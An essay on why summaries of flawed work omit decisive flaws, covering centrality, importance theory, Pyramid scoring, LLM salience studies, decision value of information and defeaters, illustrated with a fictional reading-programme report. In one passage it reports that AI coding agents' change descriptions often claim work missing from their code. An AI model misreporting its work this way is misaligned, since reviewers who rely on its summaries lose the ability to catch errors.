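# Salience versus decisiveness in summaries of flawed work

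## What a summary does, and an example with three flaws

A summary is a short text that people read before a longer one, or instead of it. Programmers have tried to automate summarization since the 1950s. Today large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, summarize medical records, meetings, scientific papers and the work of other AI systems. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, define summarization as distilling the most important information from a source for a particular user and task.

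A reviewer has to accept a piece of work, reject it or look into it further, and the right choice sometimes depends on a small detail, such as one doubtful assumption or one wrong index in a program. A summary can leave that detail out and still be accurate, well written and a fair picture of the whole. The reviewer then approves work they might have sent back.

### Why reviewers read summaries

People read summaries mostly because they don't have time to read the full record. Doctors have had this problem for years. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, cite evidence that doctors' notes grew 60% longer over a decade and that a doctor spends more than five minutes reviewing one patient's chart.

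An AI agent is an LLM that works through a long task by itself, reading files, editing them and running tests. It produces changes faster than people can read them. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most code changes that agents submit get no review, and that other agents often carry out the reviews that do happen. People who review a change usually see the changed lines and a description the agent wrote. Each change also has a log of the agent's steps, but the log is often too long to use during a review.

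For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large company. Some still read every line of serious code, while others skimmed plans, test results and the agent's closing summary of its changes. One developer described checking that summary against the agent's stated reasoning and concluding, "okay, it did the right thing based on what it said." Dhanorkar and colleagues don't call this lazy, and they seem right, because someone who has to reread everything has lost much of what they gained by delegating.

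Showing people more of the record doesn't obviously fix it either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of an agent that operates a web browser. People who saw the full list of steps found the display tiresome and missed small errors that mattered. A summary of the overall process could hide mistakes in individual steps. A redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had got it right.

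### Extracts, abstracts and the compression ratio

*Automatic Summarization* (Nenkova and McKeown, 2011) distinguishes two basic kinds of summary. An extractive summary strings together sentences copied exactly from the source, while an abstractive summary conveys the main information in the summarizer's own words.

Zhang and colleagues describe extraction as a labeling task. The program labels each of the source's *n* sentences 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and the summary consists of the *m* sentences it keeps, with *m* much smaller than *n*. An abstractive system, as LLMs usually are, writes the summary one word at a time, choosing each word based on the source and what it has written so far. It can merge ten sentences into one or replace a list with a generalization.

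Extracts and abstracts can go wrong in different ways. Zhang and colleagues call extracts inherently faithful, since every sentence comes from the source, and warn that abstracts can contain things the source does not support. This slightly overstates the reliability of extracts. Lin (2009), in the encyclopedia entry *Summarization*, points out that a copied sentence may begin with "it" or "they" and seem to refer to the wrong thing when separated from the sentences around it. An extract also cannot include an observation that no source sentence makes, whereas an abstract could in principle, if the summarizer noticed it.

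The compression ratio is the length of a summary divided by the length of its source, so a summary that keeps 30 statements out of 600 has a ratio of 5%. Lin calls this quantity "reduction" and notes that a summary that cuts more tends to preserve less of the useful information.

Other papers define the ratio differently, which makes their figures harder to compare. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025), a study of dialogue summaries, divides the length of the source by the length of the summary, which would give 20 for the same case. *HeSum* (2024), a collection of Hebrew articles with summaries, subtracts the summary-to-source ratio from one, which would give 95%. Five percent is not extreme, since the summaries in *HeSum* average less than that.

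### Adding something false and leaving something out

Zhang and colleagues illustrate both kinds of summary with a news story about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer planning to walk on top of a 400-foot observation wheel in Florida. The article ends with his great-grandfather, who fell to his death in Puerto Rico. Neither the extract nor the abstract includes the fall. The human-written summary, which serves as the model answer, includes it and dates it to 1978, although that date doesn't appear in the article as the survey prints it.

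A summary can depart from its source by adding something or by leaving something out, and even this small example includes both. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual names for these errors in summaries of patient records. A hallucination is a statement that the record does not support, and an omission is clinically important information in the record that the summary leaves out.

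Omissions now look like a more common problem than hallucinations in medical summaries, though hallucinations have had most of the attention and the evidence is uneven. In a study by Kahl and colleagues, ten doctors commented on 147 AI summaries and flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. One summary left out that the patient was being considered for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had summarized. However, the doctors commented freely rather than checking each summary systematically, and the tool ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few notes at a time. The gap was much narrower in an evaluation of emergency department summaries cited by Lin and colleagues, in which 47% had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

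The most careful count comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had doctors go sentence by sentence through 450 notes that LLMs had written from transcripts of consultations. The headline rates were 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions, but these don't compare directly, because the first is a share of the sentences in the notes and the second a share of the sentences in the much longer transcripts. The raw counts are more useful:

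| | All cases | Major cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 286 (16.7%) |

"Major" means the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. A hallucination is more likely than an omission to be major, but there were so many more omissions that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

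Results are similar outside medicine. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) scored the model DeepSeek-R1 at about 96% for faithfulness and about 72% for completeness. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), LLMs answered questions about cancer research papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 produced no hallucinations or distortions, but they made 68 and 67 omissions respectively. An omission was anything the experts included and the model did not. The models also supplied 51 and 62 correct points that the experts left out, so some of the omissions are probably just differences in taste.

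Summaries can also be false, including those agents write about their own work. Estes and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,247 code changes by agents, in which the most common mismatch was that the description claimed work missing from the code.

The two problems can also occur together. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Models often dropped details that limit a finding, which made it sound broader than the research supported. Leaving out "in this sample", for example, can make a true sentence doubtful. The odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in LLM summaries as in human ones.

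*LOOMSUM* (2026) uses the term "grounded omission" for a summary whose content the source supports but which fails to cover the key claims. This should worry a reviewer of flawed work because it is hard to catch. Lin and colleagues explain that a checker looking for hallucinations only has to verify the claims in the summary, while a checker looking for omissions has no fixed list to work from. If a summary cuts 600 statements to 30, the first checker traces 30 statements back to the source. The second has to judge whether each of the other 570 should have been included, which takes more or less the reading that the summary was supposed to save.

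### A report on a reading programme

In a fictional example, a school district has tried out a reading programme, and researchers have written a report on the results. The report contains 600 statements, where a statement is any claim that can be checked separately, so a long sentence may contain half a dozen. A district official has to decide whether to buy the programme for every school, and will buy it if it raises reading scores by at least 5 points on average. The official reads a summary that keeps 30 of the statements.

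Twenty schools ran the programme for a year with 1,000 pupils and tested their reading in September and June. The report finds that the average score rose by 6 points, and that pupils who attended more sessions gained more. Children's reading tends to improve over a school year anyway, so the link with attendance is the report's only evidence that the programme caused the gain.

The report has three flaws, and any one of them should stop the official from simply accepting it.

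One sentence contains the assumption that missing scores are "missing at random". In statistics, this means roughly that, among pupils whose records otherwise look alike, the chance of a score being missing does not depend on what it would have been. Of the 1,000 pupils, 250 have no June score. Their September scores and attendance resemble everyone else's, so the report uses the other 750 pupils' average gain of 6 points for the whole group. But the assumption is wrong, because pupils whose reading had stalled tended to stay away on test day. If those 250 gained nothing, the true average gain is 750 × 6 ÷ 1,000 = 4.5 points, which is below the official's bar. This is a *stated flaw* because a sentence in the source expresses it, though without calling it a flaw. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same example of a choice that users should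 verify: dropping incomplete records, which can change the population that an analysis represents.

The code has a bug that pairs each pupil's attendance and September score with the *next* pupil's June score. The average gain barely changes, because the program still adds up almost exactly the same scores. But the bug ruins the link between attendance and gain, since the program now compares one child's attendance with another child's result. An apparent link can still show up, because the file lists pupils class by class. The next pupil is usually a classmate, and the classes with good attendance may just be the ones where scores were rising for other reasons. The report mentions none of this and describes the analysis as the researchers meant to run it. Because the flaw is present only in the work itself, it is an *embedded flaw*.

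Bugs like this do happen. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, re-examined papers that claimed to predict which cancer drugs would work for which patients. They found simple errors, such as shifted rows and columns, and clinical trials were already using the results to assign patients to treatments. *Reproducible Research* (2020) reports that other scientists could reproduce one such study, since retracted, only by deliberately putting errors into the code.

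The last flaw is a missing comparison. Ten other schools, without the programme, gave the same tests on the same days. The researchers had planned to compare the two sets of schools, which would have shown how much of the 6 points came from the programme and how much from an ordinary year of growing up. They never analysed the ten schools' results, and the report does not mention those schools. This is an *absent flaw*, meaning that the flaw is something not done, so there is no faulty sentence or line of code to point to.

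Here is a summary that the official might receive:

> Twenty primary schools ran a reading programme for 1,000 pupils aged eight and nine over one school year. Trained teaching assistants taught groups of five in three half-hour sessions a week, using graded books and reading aloud. The schools gave the same 100-point reading test in September and June, and outside markers graded it. According to the report, the average score rose from 48 to 54, both girls and boys improved, and pupils who attended more sessions improved more. The report concludes that the programme raised reading scores, puts the cost at £90 a pupil, and recommends extending the programme to the district's 30 other primary schools from next autumn.

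On a reasonable count, those five sentences contain 30 statements, and a fact-checker could trace each one to its source without finding anything to correct. The report does put the gain at 6 points, whatever the real gain was. Nenkova and McKeown would call this an informative summary, one that people can read instead of the document. It is not what Lin calls an evaluative summary, which also assesses the quality of the work, and nobody asked for one. The official compares the 6 points with 5 and buys the programme.

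The summary omits all three flaws. A summary this short has to drop 570 statements, and summarizers don't choose them at random. They favour content with high salience, meaning whatever they tend to include when space is short. But a flaw matters to the official for its decisiveness, meaning how much learning of it would change the verdict. The omission may be a regular effect of compression, or the official may have been unlucky, and another summary of the same length might have kept the sentence about missing scores.

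## Salience: what summarizers treat as important

The official was unlucky only if another summarizer would probably have kept different statements. Salience depends on the summarizer as well as the text, since a physician and a chatbot can keep different statements from the same paper. Researchers can measure salience by collecting summaries of several lengths and checking which statements remain in the shortest ones.

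People also use "salient" loosely for content that is frequent, prominent, surprising or interesting, but these are different properties. In the reading report, the cost of £90 a pupil might appear only once, on the last page, and almost any summary would still include it, so salience is not the same as frequency or position. Surprise depends on what the reader already believes. Nobody would have predicted a burst pipe closing one school for a week, but few summaries would mention it. Interest depends on who is reading. A parent may care mostly about one school, which a general summary will probably leave out.

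Sentence position strongly influences what summarizers treat as important, at least in news. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, cite an experiment in which a summarizer that used only sentence positions scored 40.08 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, compared with 41.31 for the full system. News articles put the main facts first, so the result may not hold for other documents. LLMs also seem to have more trouble summarizing long documents. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries of scientific papers beat LLM summaries on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 for the longest third. One suggested reason is that LLMs lose content from the middle of long inputs, though this comparison doesn't test that.

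### Centrality, with a worked case

Before LLMs, most summarization programs scored sentences on features that a computer could easily count. One of the most popular was centrality, meaning how much a piece of content resembles or connects to the rest of the document. The well-known methods TextRank and LexRank both rank content this way. In *LexRank*, Erkan and Radev (2011) hypothesize that sentences similar to many others are salient. Their system came first in more than one task at a 2004 summarization competition, so the hypothesis worked fairly well by the standards of the time.

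LexRank turns each sentence into a list of word counts and gives rarer words more weight. If *n* of the *N* documents in a large collection contain a word, its weight is log(*N*/*n*), which is close to zero for "the" and high for a medical term. LexRank then compares each pair of lists and scores their similarity from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical). It treats the sentences as a network, with stronger links between more similar ones.

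Suppose that four sentences in the reading report describe the rise in scores in overlapping words, and each pair has a similarity of 0.5. A fifth sentence contains the assumption about missing scores, and its similarity to each of the others is 0.1. The simplest measure of centrality, the weighted degree, adds up each sentence's similarities to the others:

- each sentence about the rise: 3 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6
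- the sentence about missing scores: 4 × 0.1 = 0.4

A program that has to drop one sentence drops the fifth because it uses different words from the others. It would do so whether or not the assumption were true, and whether or not the 6-point gain depended on it.

Erkan and Radev compare links to votes, and their refinement gives more weight to votes from central sentences. The method repeatedly divides each sentence's score among its neighbours until the scores stop changing. Here the four similar sentences each end up with 23.5% of the total and the outlier with 5.9%, the same four-to-one ratio as before. Erkan and Radev also count every sentence as similar to itself, which raises the degrees to 2.6 and 1.4 but leaves the order unchanged.

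Many programs penalize repetition, which could lead them to pick the outlier over some of the four sentences that nearly repeat each other. Suppose the program has already chosen one sentence about the rise, and lowers every other sentence's score by *p* times its similarity to that one. The outlier then scores higher than the remaining sentences about the rise if 0.4 − 0.1*p* is greater than 1.6 − 0.5*p*, so *p* has to be above 3. A penalty that heavy would also favour any other sentence that has little in common with the rest of the report.

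Erkan and Radev's example uses 11 sentences from news stories about Iraq's 1998 dispute with United Nations weapons inspectors. The most central sentence, which reports that Iraq refuses to back down, resembles eight of the other ten. One of the least central resembles only one other. It begins with "Nevertheless" and reports that Russia's foreign minister, who had warned against using force, also wanted Iraq to resume working with the inspectors. A reader who never saw that sentence could easily misjudge Russia's position.

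### Peyrard's theory of importance

Peyrard (2018), in *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization*, argues that centrality merely correlates with importance in the standard test collections, and tries to define importance itself. The theory treats a text as a collection of "semantic units", or atomic pieces of information. For each unit, let *s* be its share of the summary, *d* its share of the document, and *k* its share of what the reader already knows. Three quantities then describe a summary:

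| Quantity | Formula | A summary scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | *H* + Σ *s* log *s* | it keeps repeating a few units |
| Relevance | Σ *s* log *d* | its units are common in the document |
| Informativeness | −Σ *s* log *k* | its units are new to the reader |

The sums run over all units, and *H* is a constant equal to the highest possible value of −Σ *s* log *s*. A good summary has low redundancy and high relevance and informativeness.

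Giving space to rare details lowers a summary's relevance. If 12 of the report's 600 statements repeat the average gain, log₂ *d* is −5.6 for the gain and −9.2 for an assumption stated once. Keeping redundancy low discourages repeating the gain but gives no reason to choose one unused detail over another. Only informativeness could favour a rare detail, because its formula leaves out *d* and gives higher scores to whatever the reader did not already know.

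Peyrard proves that, given some simple requirements, a unit's importance must be proportional to *d*^α ÷ *k*^β, where α and β set the weight of relevance and informativeness. Suppose the official fully expected the report to announce a gain but had never thought about missing scores. We might then set *k* to 1/50 for the gain and 1/10,000 for the assumption. With α and β both equal to 1, the gain scores 1 and the assumption scores about 17. With α still at 1, the gain scores higher if β drops below about 0.47.

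So a rare detail can rank highest, but the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows how to set. The burst pipe would also score well, since *k* reflects what the reader knows, not what would change the reader's verdict. Peyrard does suggest accounting for the reader's interests by setting *k* low for topics the reader asks about.

Informativeness correlated only weakly with human scores. Peyrard compared these quantities with human scores for summaries by more than 50 programs at each of two competitions. In one task, the summaries were for someone who had already read ten earlier articles on the topic, so new information should have mattered. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.192 for relevance, 0.086 for informativeness and 0.211 for the combined formula. The test was crude because it used single words as semantic units.

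### How people condense a text

People don't have to rely on counting words. Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, propose that readers reduce a text to its gist with three rules:

- **Deletion:** drop a statement if no later statement needs it in order to make sense.
- **Generalization:** replace several statements with a broader one that covers them, such as "pupils improved" for "girls improved" and "boys improved".
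- **Construction:** replace several statements with the larger event they normally belong to. "Peter went to Paris by train" can stand for going to the station, buying a ticket and boarding.

Readers apply the rules repeatedly, with a stricter standard of relevance each time, until only something like a title remains. If a statement counts as relevant in *n* rounds and each round gives it a chance *m* of being reproduced, its overall chance is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. If *m* is 0.5, a statement relevant in one round has a 50% chance of appearing in the summary, and one relevant in three rounds has an 87.5% chance.

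Under the deletion rule, a summarizer keeps whatever the reader needs to understand the rest of the text, but can delete an assumption that must be true for the rest to be correct. Anyone can understand "the average score rose by 6 points" without knowing what the researchers assumed about missing scores, so a summarizer following the rule deletes that assumption. Construction has a similar weakness, since it replaces the steps people took with the steps such an activity normally involves.

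However, the reader's goal, which Kintsch and van Dijk call a schema, controls all three rules. They give the example of someone reading a review to decide whether to see a play. The schema has slots for whatever this person cares about. Statements that fill a slot are relevant wherever they appear in the review, and the reader disregards the rest. An official with a slot for "who was missing from the June test?" would keep the sentence about missing scores.

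If a text leaves out something the reader expects, the reader tries to infer it. For example, readers will infer the purpose of a study when none is stated. This usually helps, but an official who expects any proper trial to have a comparison group might assume that a trial had one when the text doesn't include that information. If readers have no clear goal, Kintsch and van Dijk expect the outcome to be "haphazard".

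### Scoring summaries by what other people kept

People who summarize the same text keep different content, which makes it hard to grade a summary against a single model answer. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) introduces the Pyramid method, which uses this disagreement to score summaries. Several people summarize the same material, and annotators split the summaries into content units no longer than a clause. The weight of each unit is the number of summaries that contain it.

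In one of Nenkova and Passonneau's examples, four people summarized news about the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. All four mentioned that two Libyans had been accused, so this unit has a weight of 4. Three mentioned that the indictment came in 1991, so that unit has a weight of 3. Nenkova and Passonneau had the impression that when two units are related, as in this example, the one with the lower weight usually depends on the other for its meaning. A caveat depends on the claim it qualifies, so one would expect caveats to get lower weights too.

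The score is the total weight of a summary's units, divided by the highest total that the same number of units could reach. Suppose the two heaviest units each weigh 4 and several others weigh 3. The best three-unit summary then totals 11. If a summary includes one unit of weight 4, one of weight 3 and a flaw that none of the human summarizers mentioned, the flaw counts for zero and the score is 7 ÷ 11, or 0.64. Replacing the flaw with the other unit of weight 4 would raise the score to 1.

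*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes the weights as measures of importance, but more exactly they measure what a group of human summarizers found salient. If those people miss a flaw, a summarizer that mentions it loses points for the space it uses. Peyrard's human scores came from the Pyramid method, so the weak result for informativeness may partly reflect what the scoring rewards.

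The weights are also unstable with only a few summaries. One person's summary of news about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three other summaries but 0.52 against nine. It had left out four facts that were popular in the larger group. Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that reliable scores need at least five reference summaries.

### What LLMs keep as summaries get shorter

Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, measured salience directly by giving LLMs less and less space. Thirteen models, the newest being GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 from 2024, wrote summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The sources were 200 abstracts of randomized medical trials, 185 related-work sections from language technology papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. The prompt specified a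 length but no purpose, so it supplied nothing like Kintsch and van Dijk's schema.

To track what the summaries kept, the study used GPT-4o to write questions that summaries in each field typically answer, such as what condition a trial treated. Merging duplicates left 10 to 21 questions per field. Another model answered the questions from the full source and split each answer into separate claims. A checking program then calculated the share of those claims that each summary supported. A summary that supported three of an answer's four claims scored 0.75 for that question.

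The models dropped content in a fairly consistent order. For the medical trials, the study's topic and the condition treated appeared even in 10-word summaries, while study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. When a model summarized the same text again, it mostly kept the same claims. Agreement between runs was about 0.80 for the trials and 0.75 for the other sources, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement fell slightly in longer summaries, perhaps because the choice among less salient details is closer to chance. So if the summary in the example came from a model like these, the official probably wasn't just unlucky.

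How common a topic was across the field did not by itself predict whether the models kept it. Only 26% of the trial abstracts discussed adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts consistently represented them. This does not show whether repeating a point within a single document makes a model more likely to keep it.

Trienes and colleagues also asked 18 experts, including three physicians for the medical trials, to rate how important each question was for a summary. The models rated the same questions. These are some of the examples they give, all on a scale from 1 to 5:

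| Question | In models' summaries | Models' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome (trials) | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Comparison between the groups (trials) | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Significant statistical results (trials) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Implications and recommendations (trials) | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Limitations (astrophysics) | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

The summaries gave more space to recommendations than to the evidence for them, while the physicians wanted the reverse. The first column uses the 200-word summaries, which had room for most of the text because the trial abstracts averaged only 290 words. The method may explain part of the low score for statistical results, because an answer that lists many figures loses points for each one the summary omits.

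A model's ratings of what matters are a poor guide to what its summaries include. The correlation between the two averaged 0.33, and the best model reached only 0.56. The summaries matched experts' ratings even less, averaging 0.24. But the experts often disagreed with each other too, with a correlation of 0.46 among the physicians and just 0.16 among the astrophysicists, so no summarizer could have satisfied all of them. The experts were also rating questions in general, and might have chosen differently when writing summaries themselves.

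The experts did not care much about limitations either. One astrophysicist considered them unnecessary in a summary, and another wanted readers to think about them for themselves. Replacing an LLM with a human expert would therefore not guarantee that a summary keeps a caveat.

### Newer models

Models have improved a lot since 2024, and what they treat as salient can change with training. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) cites work by Peter and colleagues in which topics gained or lost prominence at different stages of training within one model family.

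The closest follow-up is *What Matters to an LLM?* by Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026). They collected 274,330 summaries of news articles, chat conversations and French call-centre dialogues from seven models, most of them small. Each model summarized every source ten times, at lengths from 10 to 100 words, and they scored a word's importance as the share of those summaries that included it. Names and core concepts scored highest, and supporting details usually scored in the middle. About half of the scores were 0.1, meaning the word appeared in only one of the ten summaries.

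The models' choices resembled each other and differed sharply from those of TextRank, simple word counts and a method that favours the opening words. Human summaries fell in between. This weakens the case for using centrality to predict what an LLM will drop. The five-sentence example describes LexRank accurately, but an LLM might keep the outlier if it identified that sentence as important.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe reached a similar conclusion about centrality when they tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. They used 120 web documents in which at least 12 readers had highlighted passages for themselves. The models ranked the sentences by importance and kept the top 20%. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the sentences that readers had highlighted most, compared with 19.9% of other sentences of similar length and position. When each document was weighted equally, the difference was 19.6 percentage points.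 A program that used only centrality had a difference of 9.8 points, but adjusting for centrality reduced GPT-5.4's by only about 1 point.

Where a comparison was possible, GPT-5.4 predicted the highlights about as well as a single human reader did, and Claude Opus 5 scored somewhat higher. This seems to conflict with the weak match that Trienes and colleagues found between models and people. Nakayashiki and Watanabe do not resolve the conflict, but they point out that their models ranked sentences instead of writing summaries, and that highlighting a passage is different from rating a question. Readers also highlight what they want to keep, which need not include a doubtful assumption. Neither of these newer studies covered statistical results or limitations separately, so the low scores in the table may be out of date.

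GPT-5.4's advantage fell to 0.083 when it could keep only 5% of the sentences, the same ratio as in the official's summary. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because keeping fewer sentences limits how large the advantage can be. The wording of the prompt mattered about as much. On a fixed set of documents, the advantage was 0.158 when the prompt asked which sentences were important to keep, but only 0.074 when it asked which ones a typical reader would highlight.

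## Decisiveness: when one detail changes the verdict

A reader can highlight a sentence, and a model can keep it in a summary, without the sentence affecting what anyone decides. A detail is decisive for a reader if adding it to the summary would change their verdict. The official in the example would buy the programme after reading the summary alone, but not after also learning that pupils whose reading had stalled tended to miss the June test.

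American courts use a similar test when prosecutors fail to disclose evidence. The evidence is "material" if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have led to a different result. That probability can be below 50%, as long as it is high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Smith v. Cain* (2012), an eyewitness had identified Juan Smith at his murder trial. The prosecution had not disclosed that the same witness said shortly after the murders that he could not identify any of the perpetrators.

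Smith got a new trial, but one justice of the U.S. Supreme Court dissented, arguing that Smith had not shown a reasonable probability that the statement would have persuaded the jury. Judges can apply the same test to the same record and disagree because nobody can know what verdict the jury would have reached. Decisiveness is likewise clear enough to define, but judging it often means guessing what someone would have done.

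### What a detail is worth

A yes-or-no test can't show which of two decisive details a summarizer should keep, but decision theory offers a way to put a number on each. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) describes the expected value of information as the expected benefit of knowing something better before making a decision. The benefit comes from making fewer wrong decisions.

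Suppose the official thinks there is a 90% chance that the report is sound. Accepting sound work is worth 10, accepting unsound work costs 50, and rejecting the work is worth 0. These are the average results:

- accepting without knowing whether there is a flaw: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4
- finding out first, and rejecting the report if there is one: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Finding out is therefore worth 5. In general, the value of finding out is E[max *B*] − max E[*B*], where *B* is the benefit of an action and E means the average over everything that might be true. The first term is the average benefit if the reader learns the truth and then picks the best action. The second is the best average benefit if the reader chooses without knowing.

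The report's topic would score highly on any measure of centrality, but it is worth 0 by this standard. Learning that the report is about reading leaves the chance of a flaw at 10%, so the official accepts it either way. A summary without the topic would still be useless, because the official has to know what they are buying. The calculation measures only what a detail adds to what the reader already knows.

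The 5 is also an average, and it is the right number for an official deciding whether to pay someone to look for a flaw. Nine times out of ten, the official learns that there is no flaw and accepts the report as before. The other time, the official avoids a loss of 50. So a summarizer that has already found the flaw should treat leaving it out as a loss of 50.

Most details only shift the odds, but a small shift can change the decision if the official has a third option. Suppose the official can investigate, at a cost of 6, and find out for certain whether the report is sound. At a 10% chance of a flaw, investigating is worth 9 − 6 = 3, so accepting is still better. Then the official reads in the summary that the researchers assumed scores were missing at random, which raises the estimated chance of a flaw to 15%. Accepting is now worth 8.5 − 7.5 = 1 and investigating is worth 8.5 − 6 = 2.5.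 The caveat changes the decision from accepting to investigating, even though with these payoffs the official wouldn't reject the report outright unless the chance of a flaw was above 40%.

On the other hand, a detail can resolve a lot of uncertainty and be worth almost nothing. Jackson and colleagues model how many strokes a city or region might prevent each year by halving air pollution from transport, and get a 95% range of 118 to 806. If policymakers would go ahead for anything over 50, learning the exact number would almost never change their decision.

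### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A flaw can change a verdict without showing that the conclusion is false. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock uses the term "defeater" for new information that would force someone to give up a conclusion that was reasonable on the earlier evidence.

A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. Someone who has seen only white swans might conclude that all swans are white, and seeing a black swan would rebut that conclusion. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the conclusion, which may still be true. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist called Herbert says that not all swans are white. Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert could be right by accident, but his word is no longer a good reason to believe that not all swans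 are white.

Most methodological flaws are undercutting, because a method connects the evidence to the conclusion. The bug in the reading report spoils the evidence about attendance, but it doesn't show that attending sessions is useless. Without the comparison, the official can't tell how much of the gain came from the programme, though all of it might have. Rebutting the report would usually take more work, such as analysing the other ten schools and finding that their scores rose by 6 points too. Learning that the absent pupils, whose scores are missing, were different undercuts the 6-point average, while learning that they gained nothing rebuts it, because the true average is then 4.5.

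An undercutting defeater is enough for the official, because the district wants good evidence before it spends the money and doesn't need proof that the programme fails.

*Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (2018) describes a challenge from the philosopher Scott Sturgeon, who argues that an undercutting defeater works only in combination with a belief about what the original conclusion was based on, while a rebutting defeater works by itself. Whether or not he is right in general, this is a practical problem for summaries. "Pupils whose reading had stalled often missed the June test" won't worry an official who doesn't know that the 6 points came only from pupils who took the test, so a useful summary must include both facts.

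Defeaters can have defeaters. In Pollock's example, Simon's remark restores the original conclusion that all swans are white by removing the only reason to doubt it. Suppose the researchers had tested the 250 absent pupils in July and found that they had also gained 6 points. The sentence describing this would be decisive because it would remove a serious doubt about the report. A summary that kept the doubt but left out the July test would lead the official to reject good work.

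### Chains and independent supports

The damage a flaw does also depends on where it is in the argument. Under Pollock's rules, an argument fails if any one of its inferences fails, but a conclusion stands as long as at least one argument for it stands.

Suppose a conclusion depends on six necessary steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being sound. The chance that all six are sound is 0.98⁶, or 88.6%. With the payoffs above and no option to investigate, the official accepts any conclusion with more than a five-in-six chance (83.3%) of being sound, including this one. A flaw in any one step reduces that chance to zero.

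Now suppose the conclusion has three independent supports, any of which would be enough, and each has only a 60% chance of being sound. The chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. If the official learns that one is flawed, the chance falls to 84%, which is just high enough to accept. If the official learns that a second is flawed, it falls to 60% and the official should reject the report, even though neither flaw alone would have changed the verdict.

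Pieces of evidence that look independent often rely on the same assumption. The reading report gives separate gains for girls and boys, but both come from the 750 pupils who took the June test, so both depend on the same assumption about that group. The only evidence that the programme caused the gain is the link with attendance. If the researchers had also compared the two sets of schools and found a clear difference, the bug would have mattered much less. To judge how decisive the bug is, a summarizer therefore has to look at the other evidence for the conclusion as well.

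### Cases that strain the definition

Some bugs are real but harmless. The bug in the reading report barely changes the average gain, so an official who only wants to know whether scores rose could safely ignore it. But nobody knows this until someone fixes the code and reruns it, and until then the bug is a good reason to investigate. Whether a flaw is decisive depends on what else the reader knows, so a decisive flaw can become irrelevant after a rerun.

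Two flaws can also cancel out, so a summary that mentions only one can lead readers to a worse verdict than a summary that mentions neither. Suppose the June test was harder than the September one and hid 2 points of each pupil's progress. The 750 pupils then really gained 8 points. If the other 250 gained nothing, the average for everyone is 750 × 8 ÷ 1,000 = 6, which is what the researchers reported. An official who hears only about the missing scores will think the answer is 4.5 and turn down a programme that meets the 5-point bar.

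Accountants have a stricter rule for errors that offset each other. Under guidance from the staff of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, summarized in FindLaw's *SEC Issues Staff Accounting Bulletin On "Materiality" In Preparing Financial Statements*, companies and their auditors have to assess each error separately as well as all the errors together. The staff also warned against treating a serious error as cured because another one offsets it. This makes sense if different readers rely on different figures. But by the counterfactual test, the pair of flaws in the reading report is not decisive for an official who cares only about the average.

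The opposite case is when several flaws are decisive only together. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should consider the combined effect of withheld evidence, not each item separately. A summarizer that scores sentences one at a time makes the mistake the Court warned about and could drop every flaw in the set.

Finally, which flaws are decisive depends on what the reader is deciding. A district that would buy the programme for a 4-point gain can disregard the missing scores, since a gain of 4.5 is still enough, but it should still worry about the missing comparison.

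### The Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet

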